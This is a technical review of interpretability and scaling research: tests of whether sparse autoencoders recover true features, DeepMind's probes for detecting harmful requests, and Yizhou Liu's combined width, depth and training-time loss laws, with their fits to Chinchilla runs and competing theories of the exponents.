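Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover features from data that fit the superposition picture exactly. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data.

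With realistic, very unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other autoencoders 7–9%, while explaining about 71% of the variance. They found the common features and missed the rare ones. A dictionary can miss most features and still explain most of the variance because the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity in this data. Every rare feature was present in the hidden states by construction, so even if Liu's strong regime correctly describes language models, which would mean they represent rare features, a sparse autoencoder may not find those features.

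This test was harsh because k·ln(n/k) for 20 active features out of 3,200 is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. But TopK succeeded when features were equally frequent, so the crowding alone didn't make recovery impossible. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a similar gap with nested features, where one feature occurs only when another does. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7 with its closest latent. The runs covered ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, and the learned activations were about ten times denser than the true ones, so stronger sparsity settings might do better.

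The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were partly random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.69 for detecting concepts, against 0.72. These small gaps undermine the scores, but they are weaker evidence against the autoencoders than they seem, because one of the random versions could still adjust its directions. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its starting point, so it could gain a component of up to 0.6 along a real feature. That is about 30 times the typical overlap of 0.02 between random directions at that width.

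Sparse autoencoders can be tested on a practical task without knowing what the true features are. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a Gemma chat model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the hidden state was nearly perfect. A probe on a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

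Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the hidden states. These did worse on the new jailbreaks too, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information. A linear probe is a direct reading, so interference wasn't the obstacle. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many features, in which case even a correct dictionary could detect it poorly. The autoencoders did help the team spot accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could do that kind of debugging about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

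The DeepMind team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods it can test on concrete safety tasks. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, where researchers don't yet know which feature to train a probe for.

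## What the toy models imply for forecasting larger models

The 1/m width law alone is not enough to forecast a larger language model, because developers who widen a model usually add layers and train it on more text too. In 2026 Liu and co-authors proposed separate laws for depth and training time and combined them with the width law in one formula.

### Depth: similar layers average out their errors

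Each transformer layer adds an update to the hidden state. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Yizhou Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) considered three ways extra layers could help. Each layer might handle a higher level of abstraction than the last, the layers might follow a smooth path in ever smaller steps, or they might all make roughly the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel.

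They measured how far each layer rotates the hidden state. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers rotated it by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer rotated it less, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. This counts against the idea that layers build successive levels of abstraction, because if they did, a deeper model would keep the same early layers and add new ones on top. Successive updates also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which counts against the idea that the layers move the hidden state along a smooth path.

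If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is proportional to 1/√ℓ. The loss grows as the square of the error near its minimum, so the part of the loss caused by these errors is proportional to 1/ℓ. A smooth path would instead give 1/ℓ³ in a fully trained network.

Liu and colleagues reproduced both laws by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed 128-layer "teacher". When the teacher's layers had unrelated random weights, the depth exponent was close to 1. When its layers were identical, the exponent rose to 3 if the teacher's output probabilities were fairly even. If they were peaked, with nearly all the probability on a few options, the exponent was again about 1 because training had not finished. Next-token probabilities are also peaked, so establishing averaging in a language model requires the hidden-state measurements as well as an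 exponent of 1.

### Training time: the softmax bottleneck

A language model converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. A confident prediction therefore needs large differences between scores. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that these differences grow more and more slowly during training.

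The argument is simplest in the form used by Yizhou Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. Let β be the spread of the scores, and suppose the top two scores for some input differ by βg. The runner-up gets a probability of roughly e^(−βg), which is negligible unless g is smaller than about 1/β. Almost all the remaining loss therefore comes from near-ties. In varied data, g takes all values down to zero, so the share of inputs that are near-ties is proportional to 1/β. Training moves β down the slope of the loss:

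L ∝ 1/β

dβ/dτ ∝ −dL/dβ ∝ 1/β²

β ∝ τ^(1/3), and so L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The derivation does not use feature frequencies. It holds only while β is large but still far below the value that would match the true probabilities. The loss should fall faster as β gets closer to that value.

Yizhou Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent freely in four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. But the spread of the models' output scores stopped growing partway through training, while the loss kept falling at the same rate. They first attributed this to weights changing direction instead of size. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore later proposed that it comes from the attention heads, which use their own softmax to weight earlier tokens. To test this, they trained a small Pythia model to match another model's scores under squared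 error, which bypasses the output softmax. The tail of the loss curve still followed a one-third power law, and the scores inside some attention heads still grew roughly as τ^(1/3). The exponent is therefore better supported than the original account of where in the model it comes from.

### The combined formula

Adding the three laws to the floor L₀ gives

L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + L₀

The sum is an assumption that ignores interactions, such as a narrow model also making worse use of its layers. These interactions should matter less in large, well-trained models.

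A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, substituting ℓ = N/(12m²) turns the first two terms into c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N, which is lowest when m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). The best width is therefore a constant multiple of the depth. At that ratio, N grows as m³, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3).

If each training token is new and the learning-rate schedule keeps its shape, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D. The formula becomes

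L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + L₀

Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, the loss is lowest when the first two terms are equal, so N and D both grow as √C and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute, with eight times the parameters and eight times the data.

For example, take a model with 4,096 dimensions and 64 layers, which has about 13 billion parameters. Using the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla runs, its best training set is about 470 billion tokens. Its loss of 2.06 is then the sum of a width term of 0.093, a depth term of 0.047, a data term of 0.140 and a floor of 1.785. Using 64 times as much compute would lower the loss to 1.92, a drop of about 7%.

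### How well the formula fits

The best evidence comes from about 240 Chinchilla training runs, which cover many widths, depths and amounts of data. Liu and colleagues left out the 40 runs with the highest loss and fitted all the exponents freely. They got 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The predicted loss was off by an average of 0.4%, both on the runs used for fitting and on runs held out at random.

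These stated uncertainties are too small because they don't account for the choice of which runs to exclude. When Liu and Gore dropped only the 10 runs with the least data, the width exponent was 0.87 ± 0.06 and the data exponent was 0.34 ± 0.01. Over a thousandfold increase in data, exponents of 0.30 and 0.34 give data terms that differ by about a third. The random hold-out test doesn't address this, since it checks predictions for model sizes already in the fit. A forecaster would want to test whether a fit to the small runs predicts the large ones.

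The floor matters just as much for long extrapolations. DeepMind originally estimated it at 1.69, and Liu and Gore's two fits to nearly the same data gave 1.785 and 1.762. These estimates span about 0.1, while the reducible loss left after the 64-fold increase in the example is only 0.14.

The Pythia models provide good evidence for the time law but little for the width and depth laws. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and estimated two coefficients and a floor from just six models. Fitting the exponents freely to Farseer, a separate model family with about 400 data points, gives 0.30 ± 0.01 for parameters and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. But width and depth always grow in proportion in Farseer, so the width and depth laws can't be tested separately on it.

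### What Yizhou Liu forecasts

Liu and Gore expect changes in data and architecture to alter the coefficients but not the exponents. They predict, for example, that splitting a model into specialised "experts" or running the same layers repeatedly will not change any of the three exponents. Coefficients can still matter a lot. Because the compute exponent is only 1/6, a 10% cut in the compute coefficient lowers loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute (1/0.9 to the sixth power).

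They also argue that the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the supply of unique text does. On their account, loss falls slowly because gradients fade, so further passes over a large, varied dataset should keep reducing it. Neither the fits nor the toy experiments can test this, because both used new data at every step, so steps and data increased together. A model trained repeatedly on the same text will eventually start to memorise it, and the theory doesn't predict when.

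The width law must end once the model has as many dimensions as features, because every feature can then have its own perpendicular direction. If the features are tokens, that happens at roughly the vocabulary size, about 50,000 dimensions. By 25,000 dimensions the Welch bound is half of 1/m, so the loss could fall faster than the law predicts. If abstract features count too, the law ends later. Yizhou Liu says he can't estimate how many features a language model needs, but he sees no sign of saturation in the overlaps between token directions at current widths.

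Liu thinks new architectures could improve the scaling exponents. If each layer built on the output of the layers before it, a fixed depth might be enough. If a model first chose a small cluster of likely tokens and then picked from it, its output would be less peaked and a fixed amount of training might be enough. With depth and training both fixed, compute C would grow as the square of the width m, and the loss would fall as 1/m, or C^(−1/2).

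| Advance | Reducible loss | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Fixed depth | C^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| Fixed training time | C^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Both | C^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Liu calls the last row his most optimistic prediction and is less confident about the half about training. His later work gives a further reason for doubt, because if attention heads are the bottleneck, changing how the model chooses its output won't remove it.

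### Do the exponents come from the data?

Most earlier theories derive the exponents from the data. The quantization model predicts exponents of a − 1 for parameters and (a − 1)/a for data, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 implies a = 1.35 and a data exponent of about 0.26. That is close to the 0.28 in DeepMind's original Chinchilla analysis, but a later refit of the same runs found 0.37.

*Physics of Skill Learning*, by Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025), suggests a correction to Michaud's assumption that a skill ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. The assumption is reasonable for plain gradient descent, in which a rare skill contributes a proportionally small gradient. But developers usually train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient. In the extreme case, the optimizer keeps only the sign of each gradient component. A common skill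 then determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it, after which the network learns the next skill with full-sized steps. In one experiment with two parity tasks, the task that was ten times rarer took only about twice as long to learn.

If skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time, the number learned is proportional to the number of steps, and the data exponent becomes a − 1, the same as for parameters. The authors call this the Domino model. For Chinchilla it predicts 0.35, which is much closer to 0.37. In Michaud's own parity experiment, the exponent for steps was about 0.45, compared with predictions of 0.4 from the Domino model and 0.29 from the original theory. But in new parity experiments with the best-performing Adam settings, the exponents mostly fell between the two models' predictions.

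The same paper contains a less tidy model, in which 1,000 skills correspond to random, overlapping directions in a smaller space of parameters. With a = 1, its parameter exponent is about 0.34, whereas the quantization and Domino models both give zero. This matches Chinchilla, but the match may be a coincidence, because the exponent in this model changes with a, and the exponent for training steps also depends on the optimizer.

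Cagnetta and colleagues derive a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 more directly, from measured statistics of language. Liu and Gore accept that this agrees with early training, when a model's predictions are still fairly even and the softmax is nearly linear, but argue that the one-third law applies once the predictions become peaked. The theory gives a rough boundary between the two regimes, which limits how freely this argument can be used to excuse a mismatch. For randomly distributed scores and a vocabulary the size of a language model's, the one-third regime starts when the scores have a spread of about 4.55, and a model needs a spread of at least 6.87 to match the unpredictability of real text.

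Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also object that Cagnetta and colleagues ignored the loss floor when they analysed their data. Leaving out the floor makes an exponent look smaller, as it probably did in Michaud's Pythia fit. If the true exponent is 1/3, the apparent exponent is 1/3 times the training term's share of the total loss. A share of 42–57% would therefore give an apparent exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the share is in that range after a few hundred million tokens, far fewer than in a normal training run.

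Barkeshli and colleagues found scaling laws in experiments whose data had no power-law structure. This supports the claim that such structure is unnecessary, but Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't explain why the time exponent is so small. Liu and Gore cite a paper they wrote with Chen and colleagues as preliminary evidence that other sets of fixed exponents exist. "Fixed" therefore means fixed for the current kind of model, and a forecast has to assume that future models will be of the same kind.

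### A test that could separate the theories

Michaud has complained that theories of scaling seldom make distinct, testable predictions. The complaint applies here, because the Domino model with a = 1.35 and Yizhou Liu's theory both predict exponents of about a third for language. More precise fits to ordinary language models are therefore unlikely to distinguish them.

Changing the data would. An experimenter could train transformers on synthetic text and vary how steeply the frequencies of its facts or skills fall with rank. The theories predict:

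| Frequency exponent a | Quantization: parameters | Quantization: data | Domino: both | Yizhou Liu: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the fitted exponents stay near 1/3 in every row and only the coefficients change, the data-based theories are wrong about transformers. If the exponents rise with a, Liu's exponents are not fixed. The experimenter would have to keep the text equally unpredictable throughout, so that the predictions stay peaked and the loss floor is known. Values of a above 1.5 would be less useful, because the width exponent in Liu's toy model starts to change there.

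So far, each side's evidence comes mainly from its own toy models. When Liu and colleagues gave their softmax model data with power-law structure, the time exponent stayed at one third. On sparse parity, the exponents clearly change with a. But parity tasks have definite answers, so they probably lack the near-ties that the one-third law depends on. Language has both near-ties and very unequal frequencies, so a fair test would need both.

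### Why a loss forecast is not a capability forecast

Even a perfect formula for the loss would not determine what a model can do. Yizhou Liu treats low loss as necessary for good performance but possibly not sufficient. He suggests that of two models with the same loss, the wider might be better at tasks that need knowledge and the deeper at tasks that need reasoning, but his formula can't distinguish them. With the Chinchilla coefficients, any width from about 20 to 180 times the depth adds less than 5% to the reducible loss, so models with quite different abilities could have almost the same forecast loss.

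Michaud's model also implies that the timing of new abilities is hard to forecast. An ability appears when a network gets far enough down its list of quanta, but this barely changes the average loss. Suppose a skill matters for one prediction in 100,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.00002. The typical error of the Chinchilla fit is 0.4% of a loss of about 2, or 0.008, which is 400 times larger. To predict when the skill will appear, a forecaster would need to know its place on the list, and the loss curve doesn't contain that information. If a task needs several skills, a network would be able to do it only after learning the rarest of them.

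In Yizhou Liu's toy models, abilities could also appear abruptly, even though interference shrinks smoothly as the model gets wider. In the earlier example of reading features one at a time, quadrupling the width only halved the noise, but that was enough to eliminate almost all the false alarms. If a few false alarms are enough to make a task fail, the same increase in width would take that task from impossible to easy.

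The formula also covers only pretraining. Liu suspects that there is a critical loss at which a model can write coherently for long enough to learn to check and correct its own reasoning. He thinks developers should stop pretraining at that point and teach further abilities in post-training. He gives no value for this threshold. Beyond it, forecasters would need to estimate separately how much post-training adds to a model's abilities.
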